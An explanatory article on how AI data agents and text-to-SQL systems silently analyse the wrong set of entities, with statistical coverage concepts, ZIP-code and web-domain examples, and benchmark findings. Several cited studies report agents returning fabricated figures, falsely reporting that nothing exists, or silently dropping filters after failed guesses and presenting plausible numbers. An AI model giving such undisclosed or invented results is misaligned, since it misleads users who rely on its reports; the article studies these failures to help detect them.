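# Silent Substitution of the Wrong Entity Set in AI-Assisted Data Analysis

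## What does it mean for an analysis to use the wrong set of things?

Silent substitution of the wrong entity set occurs when an AI system is asked about one set of things but analyzes a related set that is easier to use in the data, without telling the user. For example, it might analyze web domains instead of countries, ZIP codes (US postal areas) instead of neighborhoods, or laboratory records instead of patients. The code still runs, and the result can look reasonable.

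Text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, are prone to this error. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives a simple example: a question about the number of orders in 2023 becomes a query that counts the rows of a table named Orders whose year column holds 2023. The system has to match "how many" to a row count, "in 2023" to a filter, and "orders" to the table. If the table also holds cancelled orders, the query still runs without an error but may count more orders than the asker had in mind.

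A data agent is a language model that carries out an analysis in several steps, by finding data, running code and reading the results. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that each step can depend on what the previous one returned, so the agent makes many small choices that the user never sees. It may also have many files to choose from. *OGDA* (Zhang, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 104 tasks spread over about 1,700 files from 24 sources. It writes the correct answer to a question as a\* = p(S), where S is the few files that the question needs and p is the program that runs over them. Even a flawless program gives a wrong answer if it runs over the wrong files. The program also filters and joins the data, so an agent can open the right files and still base its calculation on the wrong things.

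### Requested set and used set

The entity set of an analysis is the collection of things it counts, compares or averages over. The requested set is the one the user asked about, and the used set is the one the computation ran on. Silent substitution means using a set other than the requested one without telling the user.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a business analyst who wants to know in which region active customers brought in the most revenue on average during the previous quarter, leaving out trial accounts. An agent might include the trial accounts and average over too many customers, or it might group revenue by sales office instead of by the customer's region and compare offices. Either way, the analyst gets the name of a region. In the paper's clinical example, an agent selects patients by visit date when the question called for diagnosis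 date.

Such results belong to a broader class called silent errors, which are wrong results that come with no crash, warning or stated doubt. Zhou and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for much the same thing, a run that ends without an explicit error but gives an incorrect or incomplete output. A silent substitution does not always produce a wrong number. Dutta and Moharir point out that a query with a missing filter sometimes returns the expected answer for the current data, but may no longer do so after the next database update.

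### The survey statistician's version

Statisticians described most of this problem long before language models existed, and they call it coverage error. Statistics Canada's guidelines, *Coverage and frames*, define the target population as the units someone wants information about. A frame is any list, material or device that identifies those units and gives access to them, such as a business register or a set of addresses. Coverage errors are the differences between statistics for the target population and statistics for the population on the frame.

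Provost (2003), in *Standards and Guidelines for Reporting on Coverage*, distinguishes four populations. A researcher may start with an ideal population, say the pupils who pass through Canada's elementary schools. The target population narrows this to all elementary pupils in a given year. The survey population leaves out those who are too costly or too hard to reach, and the frame population is everyone on the list the survey uses. Provost calls the gap between the target and survey populations a deliberate restriction, and uses the term "coverage error" only for the gap between the survey population and the frame.

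The requested set corresponds to the target population, and the used set corresponds to the frame population. The parallel holds even when no one draws a sample, since Provost applies the same concepts to censuses and administrative records. The practical difference is that a statistician chooses and documents the frame for a survey, while the frame in an automated analysis is whatever table the agent opened. If the agent does not report a restriction, the user cannot tell whether it was deliberate or accidental.

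### Two measures of mismatch

Take an invented company. A manager asks for a figure about its 200 employees, and the agent works from a file of 230 people who hold a door badge. The two groups have 180 people in common. Twenty employees work from home and have no badge, and fifty badge holders are contractors on another firm's payroll. Two shares describe the mismatch:

- Share of the requested set left out: 20 / 200 = 10%
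- Share of the used set that does not belong: 50 / 230 ≈ 22%

Official statistics has close equivalents. Provost defines the undercoverage rate as the number of units missing from the frame divided by the number in the survey population. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, defines the over-coverage rate in its *ESS Guidelines for the Implementation of the ESS Quality and Performance Indicators* (2014) as the proportion of units on the frame that are outside the target population.

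Comparing the sizes of the two sets can't replace calculating these shares, because extra and missing members offset each other. The badge file gives a headcount 15% too high because it includes fifty contractors and omits twenty employees. With only twenty contractors, the headcount would be exactly 200, the correct number, even though a tenth of the employees would be missing and a tenth of the people in the file would be contractors. For this reason, Statistics Canada asks for the components of coverage error in censuses as well as the net figure.

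For an average, the damage depends on how unlike the others the misplaced people are. Let *a* be the share left out and *b* the share that does not belong. Let *m* be the average among the people in both sets, *m*(missing) the average among those left out and *m*(extra) the average among the outsiders. Then

average over used set − average over requested set = *b* × (*m*(extra) − *m*) − *a* × (*m*(missing) − *m*)

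Suppose the manager wants average years of service, and the 180 people in both sets average six years, the home workers three and the contractors one. The true average is 5.7 years, but the badge file gives about 4.9. If all three groups averaged six years, the same mismatch would not affect the result. Even a small mismatch can matter. When Provost wrote, fewer than 2% of Canadian households had no telephone, but they differed from the rest in income and mobility, so researchers using telephone surveys had to monitor them.

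Provost regards overcoverage as usually the less serious of the two mismatches, because an analyst who can identify the wrongly included units can remove them. If the badge file has a column for employer, the analyst can remove the contractors, but only if someone checks that column. The home workers can't be recovered from the file because they aren't in it.

Both measures also need some independent record of the requested set. Eurostat notes that the over-coverage rate adds little when the same administrative data also define the target population. An agent that takes "employee" to mean "badge holder" will find no mismatch, however large the real one is. Eurostat's formula also counts units of unknown status as belonging to the target population unless there is strong evidence otherwise. If ten of the fifty contractors had no employer on record, the rate would be 40 / 230, or about 17%,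 instead of 22%.

### How the two sets can relate

The set is **too narrow** when it leaves out some of the requested things and includes nothing that wasn't requested. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) uses the term "silent data subset" for a version of this in company databases, where a query runs successfully but returns incomplete data, for example because it lacks a required link between two tables.

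The set used is **too wide** when it contains everything in the requested set and other things as well. The extra things might be trial accounts, as in the revenue question, or dead people who still appear in a population register.

**Overlapping.** Each set has members that the other lacks, as with the badge holders. Eurostat's *Glossary:Coverage* (2021) gives a real example from cause-of-death statistics, which should cover all deaths of a country's residents in a year. But some countries lack information on residents who die abroad, and some include visitors who die within their borders.

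Sets that are **different in kind** have no members in common, as when an analysis uses laboratory records in place of patients, or postal areas in place of communities. The two shares mean nothing until someone connects the sets with a crosswalk, a table that maps the members of one set to those of the other, often with weights.

*Topics of statistical theory for register-based statistics*, a 2011 conference paper by Li-Chun Zhang of Norway's statistical office, shows how common this is in government data. A register of examination results has one entry per result, so one person can appear many times. A job register records events such as hirings and dismissals, while labor statistics are about people. An average over the raw entries gives the most weight to the people with the most entries. If one patient has eight blood tests that all read 9, and two other patients have one test each that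 reads 5, the average over tests is 8.2 and the average over patients is about 6.3. Once a crosswalk assigns each test to a patient, the ordinary measures apply again, and patients who never had a test count as left out.

Building the crosswalk is harder when the mapping is not many-to-one. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* attributes this error to the lack of a one-to-one match between frame units and target units, including cases where one frame unit stands for several target units. In Provost's example, a researcher wants the incomes of individuals, but the only available file lists households. Zhang adds that two groupings of the same people may not fit inside each other. A couple's adult son who lives elsewhere with a partner belongs to his parents' family but to a different dwelling, so no table can convert families into dwellings without going back to the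 individuals.

Some crosswalks also require judgment. An enterprise made up of several legal units in different industries usually gets a single code for the industry that seems most important, so totals by enterprise may disagree with totals by legal unit. Other crosswalks can be plainly wrong. *Beyond Document Retrieval* warns of joins on an identifier column that exists in two tables but holds an account number in one and identifies a service in the other.

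### When a proxy is acceptable

A proxy is something measured in place of what was asked for, and much good research depends on proxies. According to Provost, a survey should define its target and survey populations and explain the restrictions. If its units differ in type from those in the target population, it should also include a justification and an analysis of the impact. An acceptable proxy is therefore disclosed and justified, and comes with some estimate of the error it introduces.

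In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language models steer home buyers by race in four American cities, using the racial makeup of the ZIP codes that the models recommended. They are mostly open about this choice of area. They name ZIP codes in their first research question, and in their limitations section they explain that urban studies often use census tracts but that they chose ZIP codes because of data availability. They warn that this makes the analysis coarser, since one ZIP code may contain quite different populations, and add that people in real estate more often talk in terms of neighborhoods. However, they don't estimate how much the results would change with smaller areas. They also sometimes call ZIP codes "neighborhoods" in the results, so a reader who skips the limitations could mistake a finding about ZIP codes for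 one about neighborhoods.

Of the three conditions, only disclosure decides whether a substitution is silent. If the agent reports a badly chosen proxy, the analysis is weak, but the user can reject it. An unreported proxy is a silent substitution even if it is well chosen and the error turns out to be tiny, because the user had no chance to judge it. The disclosure must also match the computation. Dutta and Moharir mention the case of a query that includes trial accounts when the explanation lists them as excluded.

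### Errors that look similar

Inventing data is a different fault from using the wrong set, because an invented number isn't computed from any set. *SilentProbe* (2026), a test of agents that query live data services, found that silent failures led to a false report that nothing was there in 41% of cases and, counted separately, to a fabricated figure in 12%. A false report of nothing can be an extreme set error, in which the agent computed over an empty result when the requested set had members.

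Using the wrong set also differs from making an arithmetic error or using the wrong formula. An agent that reports total revenue when the analyst asked for the average has calculated the wrong quantity, possibly for exactly the right customers. One way to tell these errors apart is to rerun the computation with the right set and change nothing else. If the answer is then correct, the wrong set caused the error.

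Whether a mistake produces the wrong set or a wrong fact about the right set can depend on the question. In a census, a household that forgets to list one of its members causes a coverage error, because the census counts people. A firm that forgets some of its staff on a business survey makes what Provost calls a response error, because the survey's units are firms and the number of staff is a fact about each firm. Li-Chun Zhang describes a dismissal that never reached the job register, leaving someone wrongly recorded as employed. If a user asks for the average age of employed people, the set wrongly includes that person, but if the user asks what share of adults have a job, the set is right and only that person's status is wrong.

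## How much does the answer change when ZIP codes stand in for neighborhoods, or web domains for countries?

The effect of a substitution ranges from almost nothing to a complete reversal of the answer. ZIP codes are a well-documented case because public-health researchers have long used them in place of neighborhoods, and some have measured the resulting error. The same kind of error affects counts of countries by web domain and counts of patients by database row, which can be off by a factor of forty.

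### What a ZIP code covers

The United States Postal Service introduced ZIP codes in 1963 to organize mail delivery. The Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)* explains that the Postal Service gives ranges of codes to regional post offices, which assign the codes to delivery routes. A route consists of streets, or of single addresses that receive a lot of mail, such as a high-rise building. A ZIP code is therefore a collection of addresses and has no official boundary. Places without mail delivery, such as the empty parts of the Mojave Desert, have no ZIP code.

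Anyone who maps ZIP codes has to draw the boundaries. Grubesic and Matisziw (2006), in *On the use of ZIP codes and ZIP code tabulation areas (ZCTAs)*, describe how private data companies do it. They start from the Postal Service's addresses, take account of rivers and parks, call local post offices about doubtful cases, and then trace the outlines by hand. The outlines are approximate, and in Buffalo, New York, the one for ZIP code 14225 included seven streets that belong to other ZIP codes. ZIP code areas average 12.8 square kilometers in New Jersey and 1,430 in Wyoming.

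The Census Bureau draws its own version, the ZIP Code Tabulation Area, or ZCTA. It builds ZCTAs out of census blocks, the smallest units for which it publishes counts, and assigns each block the ZIP code that most of its addresses have. An address can therefore fall in a ZCTA that doesn't match its ZIP code. Grubesic and Matisziw give the example of an imaginary street, Park Avenue. The Postal Service often divides ZIP codes along the back fences of properties, so both sides of the avenue have the code 12345. But a census block ends at the street. The houses on the south side share a block with the houses behind them, whose code is 12347, so the south side ends up in ZCTA 12347.

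Some ZIP codes have no tabulation area of their own. *ZIP Code and ZIP Code Tabulation Area Linkage*, a paper in the journal *Epidemiology*, reports that 15% of tabulation areas nationwide had ZIP codes that did not match them. Joining two files on the five-digit number drops the ZIP codes without a match, while a crosswalk can keep them. The mistake is easy to make because the Census Bureau uses the Postal Service's ZIP codes for its economic figures and tabulation areas for its population and housing figures (Census Bureau, *How can I find data for ZIP Codes on data.census.gov?*).

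The mismatch matters most for rates, which divide a count of cases by a count of people. Suppose a ZIP code has 1,000 residents and 30 of them are ill, a rate of 3%. If the tabulation area with the same number leaves out 100 of those residents, dividing the 30 cases by its population gives 3.3%. The neighboring area's rate comes out too low, because its population includes those 100 people but its case count leaves out their illnesses. Grubesic and Matisziw quote a study of cerebrovascular disease in New York State that combined hospital records by ZIP code with population by tabulation area. The researchers acknowledged the possible bias but found no research on its size.

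Neither kind of area follows neighborhood lines. The United States has no official national map of neighborhoods, so researchers often use census tracts, which are subdivisions of counties that average about 4,000 people. The Census Bureau designs tracts to be fairly uniform in population, economic status and living conditions, and keeps them relatively stable over time. But tracts are also proxies for neighborhoods. Studies that compare ZIP codes with tracts measure the difference between a coarse proxy and a finer one, which may be larger or smaller than the difference between ZIP codes and the neighborhoods residents would recognize.

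### How a boundary can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, neighborhoods A, B and C have 1,000 people each and are split between two ZIP codes. ZIP 1 covers all of A and half of B, and ZIP 2 covers the rest of B and all of C. Of the 50 people in B who have a certain disease, 40 live in the half in ZIP 1.

| Area | People | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood A | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
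| Neighborhood B | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Neighborhood C | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |
| ZIP 1 (A and half of B) | 1,500 | 60 | 4% |
| ZIP 2 (half of B and C) | 1,500 | 55 | 3.7% |

The disease is more than twice as common in C as in A. An analyst who looks up each neighborhood's ZIP code would find 4% for A and 3.7% for C, and would send help to A instead of C. No cases are missing and the arithmetic is correct, but the 40 cases from B raise A's figure and the healthier half of B lowers C's.

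A crosswalk doesn't fix this, because the usual method assumes that each ZIP code's cases are spread evenly over its population. B has half its people in each ZIP code, so it would get the average of the two rates, about 3.8%. The estimated order is then A, B, C, but the true order is B, C, A. Comparing totals would not reveal the problem, because the overall rate is 3.8% whichever areas the analyst uses.

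If the boundary instead splits B so that ZIP 1 gets the half with 10 cases and ZIP 2 gets the half with 40, ZIP 1 has 30 cases among 1,500 people (2%) and ZIP 2 has 85 (5.7%). A and C now appear in the right order, but the gap between them is too wide. Only the boundary has changed, since each ZIP code still has 1,500 people and no one has moved or fallen ill.

Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, meaning that statistics for areas depend on their boundaries. Moving the line through B changes the ZIP code rates, which is the zoning effect. Merging the two ZIP codes leaves a single rate of 3.8% and no differences to explain, which is the scale effect. Neighborhoods have the same problem, since B's rate of 5% averages one half at 8% and another at 2%. But if the user asked about neighborhoods, 5% is the correct answer for B, and an analyst who thinks smaller areas would be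 more useful can report those as well.

*Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, 2026), a review of literature from 2020 to January 2026, lists this problem among the risks of language models that work with maps. It classifies the evidence as "established mechanism, hypothetical extension", meaning that the geographic problem is well documented but the example of a language model getting it wrong is imagined.

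### The lead in Flint's water

In the best-known real case, people rather than an AI system made the substitution. In 2014, Flint, Michigan, changed the source of its drinking water, and lead began to reach residents. State officials compared children's blood tests by ZIP code and concluded that the change had no discernible effect. Richard Sadler, a geographer at Michigan State University, repeated the analysis using the children's addresses and found a clear rise in lead levels inside the city. He describes the work in *How ZIP codes nearly masked the lead problem in Flint* (The Conversation, 2016).

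The requested set was children who drank Flint's water. The water system and the city have almost exactly the same boundaries, but a third of the homes with a Flint ZIP code lie outside them. Those ZIP codes extend into eight municipalities, and only two of the residential ZIP codes are entirely within the city. The wrong set looked right because people in the surrounding townships have "Flint" in their mailing address, even though they don't live in the city or use its water.

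A third of the homes in the Flint ZIP codes were outside the city. Suppose the share of children with high lead levels rose by three percentage points in the city and stayed the same outside it, and that children were spread evenly across the homes. The share for the ZIP codes as a whole would then rise by only two points, or by less if the share outside the city fell. Dilution of this size does not erase an effect by itself, but a smaller rise is easier to dismiss as ordinary year-to-year variation. Sadler thinks the pattern would not have been striking if he had summarized the results by ZIP code.

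The remedy was simple because the data included addresses. The Center for Health Journalism's *Where you live shapes your health, but don’t rely on zip codes* adds that the state agency had no staff with expertise in geography. Sadler believes most geographers would have spotted the problem quickly.

### What the comparisons found

In the largest comparison, *The Public Health Disparities Geocoding Project Monograph* (Krieger and colleagues, 2004) compared how well ZIP codes, census tracts and block groups, which are smaller than tracts, reveal the link between poverty and ill health. The researchers used records from Massachusetts and Rhode Island, 18 measures of an area's social and economic conditions, and seven kinds of health outcome, including deaths, cancer, low birth weight and lead poisoning. The poverty rate of the census tract worked best. It consistently showed the expected rise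 in illness with poverty, and the researchers could assign 98% of their records to a tract.

They recommended that no one use ZIP codes for this purpose, because ZIP codes don't match census data in either space or time. The mismatch in time arises because the Postal Service splits, adds and abolishes ZIP codes as mail delivery requires, while a census describes one moment. A patient whose ZIP code is newer than the census has no matching population figure. If the Postal Service has split a ZIP code since the census, the code's census population is too large for the cases still recorded under it, and the calculated rate is too low.

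ZIP code and county statistics can also misdescribe the neighborhoods where patients live. *Validity of geographic-level social determinant of health metrics in pancreatic neuroendocrine tumors* compared statistics for the neighborhoods, ZIP codes and counties of 179 patients. For Black patients, the median poverty rate was 21.4% by neighborhood, 25.2% by ZIP code and 18.8% by county, though the difference between neighborhood and county was not statistically significant. Their median household income hardly differed, at $33,700 by neighborhood and $34,400 by ZIP code. For White patients, ZIP codes understated income and insurance coverage. The error differs by measure and by patient group, so an analyst can't correct ZIP code figures with a single adjustment.

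Sometimes the choice matters much less. The Child Opportunity Index rates areas on conditions that affect children's development, and its makers publish it for both census tracts and ZIP codes. *Announcing ZIP code COI estimates* reports that replacing tract values with ZIP code values made regression coefficients, which measure the strength of an association, only about 10% smaller. The index's makers consider the ZIP code version an appropriate substitute in studies of how an area's conditions relate to children's outcomes. An error of around 10% would not cast doubt on a difference as large as the one found in one such study, where hospital encounters for gunshot wounds were ten times as common among children from areas with very low opportunity as among those from areas with very high opportunity.

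The contrast with Flint comes mostly from the different questions being asked. A study of thousands of areas measures a general tendency, which usually only appears weaker when a ZIP code misrepresents some of its residents. The Flint question concerned one place, where exposure stopped at the edge of the water system. Sadler accepts ZIP codes for things that vary over large distances, such as rates of chronic disease or regional employment. Silva, Silver and colleagues (2025) could use the same reasoning to defend treating ZIP codes as neighborhoods in *A Relational Model of Neighborhood Mobility*. They used about 650 million Google Places reviews to see which ZIP codes the same people visit, looked for a broad pattern across all American metropolitan areas, and stated openly what their units were. A question about a single named neighborhood would need more precise boundaries.

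Even two maps of the same ZIP codes can lead to different findings. Grubesic and Matisziw looked for clusters of prostate cancer in New York State, first with a data company's ZIP code areas and then with the Census Bureau's tabulation areas from 2000, and found different patterns of disease. The company's file had 1,599 areas. The Census Bureau's had 1,676 codes, many of them in separate pieces, for a total of 2,450 shapes. Statistical tests for local clusters compare each area with its neighbors, and splitting an area or separating two areas with a lake changes which areas count as neighbors. When an agent reports "clusters by ZIP code," the user therefore needs to know whose map it used.

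### Web domains in place of countries

Web data seldom records which country a site comes from, but every address has an ending, and some endings suggest a country, such as .fr for France, .de for Germany and .br for Brazil. An agent asked to compare countries might group the sites by ending, which takes one line of code.

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which manages the list of domain endings, bases the two-letter ones on ISO 3166-1, a standard set of codes for countries and territories. The standard has 249 codes, while the United Nations has 193 members. Greenland, Hong Kong and Puerto Rico all have their own endings, so an analyst has to decide whether to count their sites under Denmark, China and the United States. Some endings are irregular. British sites use .uk, although Britain's code in the standard is GB. The European Union has .eu, and .su stayed in use after the Soviet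 Union dissolved. China and Russia each have a second ending in their own script, which an agent that looks only for two Latin letters will miss.

Generic endings are a larger problem. An address in .com, .org or .net doesn't identify the site's country. These endings are popular everywhere, but especially in the United States, where few companies use the national ending, .us. A ranking of countries by domain would therefore put the United States far below its real position. If the agent drops the generic endings before it calculates percentages, the results will still add up to 100%, and nothing in them will show that sites are missing.

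The opposite error comes from national endings under which anyone can buy an address. Technology companies around the world buy addresses in .ai, which belongs to Anguilla, a Caribbean territory of roughly 16,000 people. Streaming services favor Tuvalu's .tv, and Colombia's .co resembles an abbreviation of "company". The ending .io belongs to the British Indian Ocean Territory, which has no permanent civilian population. The software platform GitHub hosts its users' websites under github.io, so counting websites by ending would attribute the work of programmers worldwide to that territory.

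Suppose a user wants to know which of two countries has more software companies. Country P has 100, of which 30 use its national domain ending and 70 use .com. Country Q has 60, of which 50 use its national ending and 10 use .com. Q also sells its ending abroad, and 40 foreign software companies have bought it. Counting by ending gives 30 companies for P and 90 for Q, so P appears to have a third as many as Q when it actually has more. The count misses 70% of P's companies, and 44% of the companies it includes for Q are foreign.

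The size of the error therefore varies from country to country. Canada requires people and organizations that register a .ca address to have a connection to the country, which keeps most outsiders away. But Canadian companies don't have to use .ca, so many of them will still be missing. In a comparison with Anguilla, the main error would be missing members for Canada and extra members for Anguilla.

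A website can be tied to more than one country. Its owner may live in one, rent a server in a second and write for readers in a third, and its domain ending may not match any of them. The owner's location matters for a study of business activity, and the audience's location matters for a study of what people read. To measure the error in a particular dataset, an analyst needs a sample of sites whose relevant location is known from another source, such as a company register.

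### Rows in place of schools, accounts and patients

The same thing happens in ordinary databases without maps. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) collected examples while testing whether models tell users about such choices. One question about a database of California schools begins "Name schools in Riverside". Riverside is a city, a county and part of a school district's name, and the database has a column for each. Filtering by district returns six rows, by city seven and by county sixty.

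Using the county figure in place of the city figure gives a number almost nine times too large, which a local resident might notice. Confusing the city with the district would be harder to spot because their school counts, six and seven, are so close, even though the two lists may contain different schools.

Joins cause much larger errors. To find out how many accounts have made a certain kind of transaction, a query links the table of accounts to the table of transactions. The linked table has a row for every transaction, so an account with forty transactions appears forty times. Counting the rows counts transactions. To count accounts, the query has to ask for distinct account numbers, which in SQL takes one additional word. Xu and colleagues give the results of both methods for several questions:

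| What the question asks for | Rows | Distinct things |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in North Bohemia with a transaction involving bank AB | 2,260 | 55 accounts |
| Male patients with a normal level of a liver enzyme | 1,924 | 45 patients |
| Patients with one diagnosis and a normal protein level | 780 | 37 patients |
| Banned playing cards with a white border | 258 | 89 cards |

The row count is too high by a factor of about 41 for the accounts, 43 for the first group of patients, and about three for the cards. The factor depends on how often each account, patient or card appears in the linked table, so a user can't work back from the wrong number to the right one. All four questions come from BIRD, a widely used set of test questions for text-to-SQL systems, and in each case BIRD's answer key gives the row count.

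Someone who knows that the clinic has only a few hundred patients might notice an inflated count, but a wrong percentage gives no such clue. If five men have 40 blood tests each on file and five women have 10 each, men make up half of the patients but 80% of the records.

Averages across countries can shift in the same way. Xu and colleagues describe an influential study which reported that high public debt slows economic growth. The study averaged each country's growth over its years of high debt, then averaged those results across countries, so a country with one such year counted as much as a country with many. Average growth at high debt was −0.1% a year. With corrected data and every year counted equally, it was 2.2%. Some of that difference comes from the corrections, so the figures do not isolate the effect of counting years instead of countries. Neither unit is always right, since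 an average over countries describes the typical country, while an average over years gives more weight to countries that had more years of high debt.

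## Where in an automated analysis does the wrong set enter, and why?

Suppose a sales manager asks a data agent how much the company's customers in the South spent on average last year. The company has 100 customers there. Sixty of them placed 240 orders worth $48,000 in total, and the other forty bought nothing. The manager means all 100 customers, so the correct answer is $480. To answer, the agent has to choose a source, match words to columns, match names to stored values, join tables, decide what one row stands for, and handle any errors, and the set of customers can change at any of these steps.

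### Choosing a source

The company also has a file on its loyalty program, with a ready-made column for yearly spending. Using that file saves the agent some work:

```sql
SELECT AVG(spend_last_year) FROM loyalty_members WHERE region = 'South';
```

If 40 of the customers in the South are members and they spent $36,000, the query returns an average of $900. *ErrorLLM* (2026) lists a similar mistake in its catalog of SQL errors, in which a query uses the attendance table to answer a question about course enrollments. This would leave out students who enrolled but never came.

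*CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan et al., 2026) measured how often agents pick the wrong files. Each of its 1,009 questions was set in a file system with an average of 980 files, many on related subjects. The best agent used exactly the right files in 83% of tasks. Using an extra file also counted as an error, so the agent may have missed an essential file in fewer than 17% of tasks. Giving agents the exact file locations for a harder subset of questions raised the accuracy of one agent, running on GPT-5.5, from 44.5% to 68.9%.

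Other tests found more errors later in the analysis. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) used GPT-5 to classify 196 failed runs and concluded that agents typically select the right data but plan or implement the calculation badly. In *SANA* (2026), a test of question answering over large collections of data, the weaker of two models had 23 failures from a wrong source and the stronger had almost none. With an idealized search tool, the weaker model also had none, so some wrong-source failures occur because the search tool doesn't return the right file.

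### Matching a word to a column

Two tables may both have a column called "region". In the customers table it might record where the customer lives, and in the orders table which sales office took the order:

```sql
WHERE customers.region = 'South'   -- where the customer lives
WHERE orders.region = 'South'      -- which office took the order
```

The second filter loses southern customers who ordered through another office and adds outsiders who ordered through the southern one.

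The wrong set can enter when a model filters on the wrong field. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 traces, or step-by-step records of what a model did, from Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Some tasks concerned orders above a certain amount, such as 24,734. Granite and Maverick sometimes compared that number with the order's ID instead of its value, and so selected orders with high IDs regardless of their value. Maverick did this in 12 of its 28 failed runs on one task. Roig suspects that training examples seldom filter money by amounts that aren't round.

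The right column may also be in a table with a less obvious name. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) stored the same invented social-media data under ten schemas (layouts of tables, columns and the links between them) in *Same Data, Different Schemas*. One question was how often people had viewed each creator's content. In one schema, creators had their own table. In another, they were in a general accounts table, while streamers, one type of creator, had a separate table. There, a model used the streamers table and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843, leaving out nearly half of the creators.

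### Matching a name to stored values

Even in the right column, the agent has to know how the company writes "South". One way to avoid missing anyone is to accept every value that begins with the word:

```sql
WHERE customers.region LIKE 'South%'
```

This also matches Southeast and Southwest, which is right only if the company counts them as parts of the South. In the data Roig used, they were separate regions, yet both Maverick and DeepSeek sometimes included them. DeepSeek also counted every order whose status was not "active" as "inactive", although "inactive" was a separate status.

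A wrong guess can also match nothing. Granite filtered for "SW" without checking which region codes existed, got a count of zero, and reported it. Kanchinadam and colleagues saw the same result when a model searched for "clip" in a column that contained "Clip".

A single line prevents most of these errors, by listing the values in the column:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT region FROM customers;
```

DeepSeek used a query like this in 27 of 30 runs on one of Roig's database tasks, and answered correctly in all 30. On a task with four spreadsheet-style files, it succeeded in 20 of 30 runs. In all ten failures, it had looked at only the first few lines of each file before writing its code.

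### Joining tables

To calculate spending per customer, the agent has to combine customers with their orders. Assume that the orders table covers only last year:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.region = 'South';
```

A plain JOIN keeps only customers who have at least one order, so the query divides $48,000 by 60 and returns $800. A LEFT JOIN also keeps customers without orders, so the query would divide by 100 and return $480.

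Whether a model selects the wrong set can depend on the schema. Kanchinadam and colleagues asked Claude how many clips users had made from each live stream. In a schema where the obvious query needed a join, Claude used LEFT JOIN and included streams with no clips. In another, a separate table linked clips to streams. Claude counted the entries in that table, but streams with no clips had no entries there, so the answer left them out. In a third, live streams shared a table with other live content, and Claude returned about 2,000 extra records because it did not filter by type.

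Joins can also treat separate entities as the same one. *EcoTable* (2026), which studies how models combine tables from large collections, describes a model that matched a column of company names to a column of vendors and treated "Alphabet Inc" and "Google Cloud LLC" as the same company because one owns the other. That match would be useful for totaling spending by corporate group, but in an analysis of individual suppliers it merges two members of the set into one.

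### Deciding what one row stands for

A shorter query gives yet another answer:

```sql
SELECT AVG(o.amount)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.region = 'South';
```

The joined table has one row for each of the 240 orders, so the result, $200, is the average order. In database design, a table's grain is what each of its rows represents. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) formally describes how joins and other operations change a table's grain.

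One case in that work involves two tables. One has a customer's revenue for each day and sales channel, and the other has the units sold for each day and product. A report needs both figures per customer and day, so an analyst joins the tables on customer and date. If a customer used three channels and bought four products in a day, the join makes 12 rows, one for every combination. Each revenue figure appears four times and each unit figure three times. Adding them up gives four times the true revenue and three times the true number of units, even though the final report has one row per customer and day, as intended.

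Testing on a small sample may not reveal the problem. If every customer in the sample used one channel and bought one product, the join produces one row per customer and the totals are correct. Karayannidis shows that software can detect this duplication from the structure of the tables before anyone runs the query, but only if someone has first declared what a row represents, because the column names alone don't determine that.

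### Recovering from an error

Programmers often write code that continues after an error, so that one bad record doesn't stop a long job. An agent might do the same with a column name it has guessed:

```python
try:
    n = (customers["region"] == "South").sum()
except KeyError:
    n = 0
```

If the column is really called SALES_REGION, the first line fails and the code reports zero customers. Without the last two lines, the program would stop with an error naming the missing column.

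Roig found this pattern in Maverick's work. When asked to count the customers in a file and calculate their average age, Maverick assumed that the "AGE_YRS" column was called "age", and its protective code produced zero customers or an average age of 0.0. Maverick still succeeded in 22 of 30 runs. In 21 of those, it recovered from an error, typically by noticing the impossible result in its output and correcting the column name.

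Other fallbacks give a more believable number. After several failed guesses at column names, Granite sometimes dropped the region filter and counted orders from the whole country. In one task, Maverick assumed other values in place of the region. The size of such a result can be plausible, so a model that only checks for impossible values will miss the error.

### The Megagon Labs study

These examples show how the set can change, but not how often. *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (Mahmud and Kandogan, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. Mahmud and Kandogan wrote 250 requests about finance, human resources and public safety, and kept the 236 that their data could answer. They gave an agent based on GPT-4o the schema, column descriptions, summary statistics and sample values, and it turned each request into SQL. They then read every query and its result.

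They judged that 153 of the 236 queries, or 65%, ran successfully but computed a different concept from the one requested. They sorted these failures into five classes:

| Class | Share of failures | Request | What the query did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative grounding | 28% | Severe collisions | Kept collisions with 10 or more people injured |
| Process reasoning | 26% | Accounts with recurring overdrafts | Kept accounts with a balance below zero |
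| Policy grounding | 19% | Reportable transactions | Kept transactions above 50,000 |
| Role confusion | 14% | Most demanding job titles | Ranked titles by number of postings |
| Quantitative reasoning | about 13% | Intersections with the highest fatality rate | Ranked intersections by total deaths |

In the first three examples, the query selects the wrong members. An account that was overdrawn once is not in recurring overdraft, so the set that includes it is too wide. The set may also be too narrow, since an account that is overdrawn every month could be in credit on the day of the query.

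Role confusion is the class closest to counting one thing in place of another. The query for demanding jobs ended with

```sql
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
```

which puts the titles with the most postings first. If a company advertises 300 warehouse jobs and two jobs for surgeons, warehouse work becomes the most demanding occupation. The postings are easy to count because each has its own row. Measuring how demanding a job is would mean comparing the qualifications that each posting requires. Mahmud and Kandogan report similar mistakes with importance, influence, risk and complexity, where the agent used a count, an activity frequency or even an identifier as evidence.

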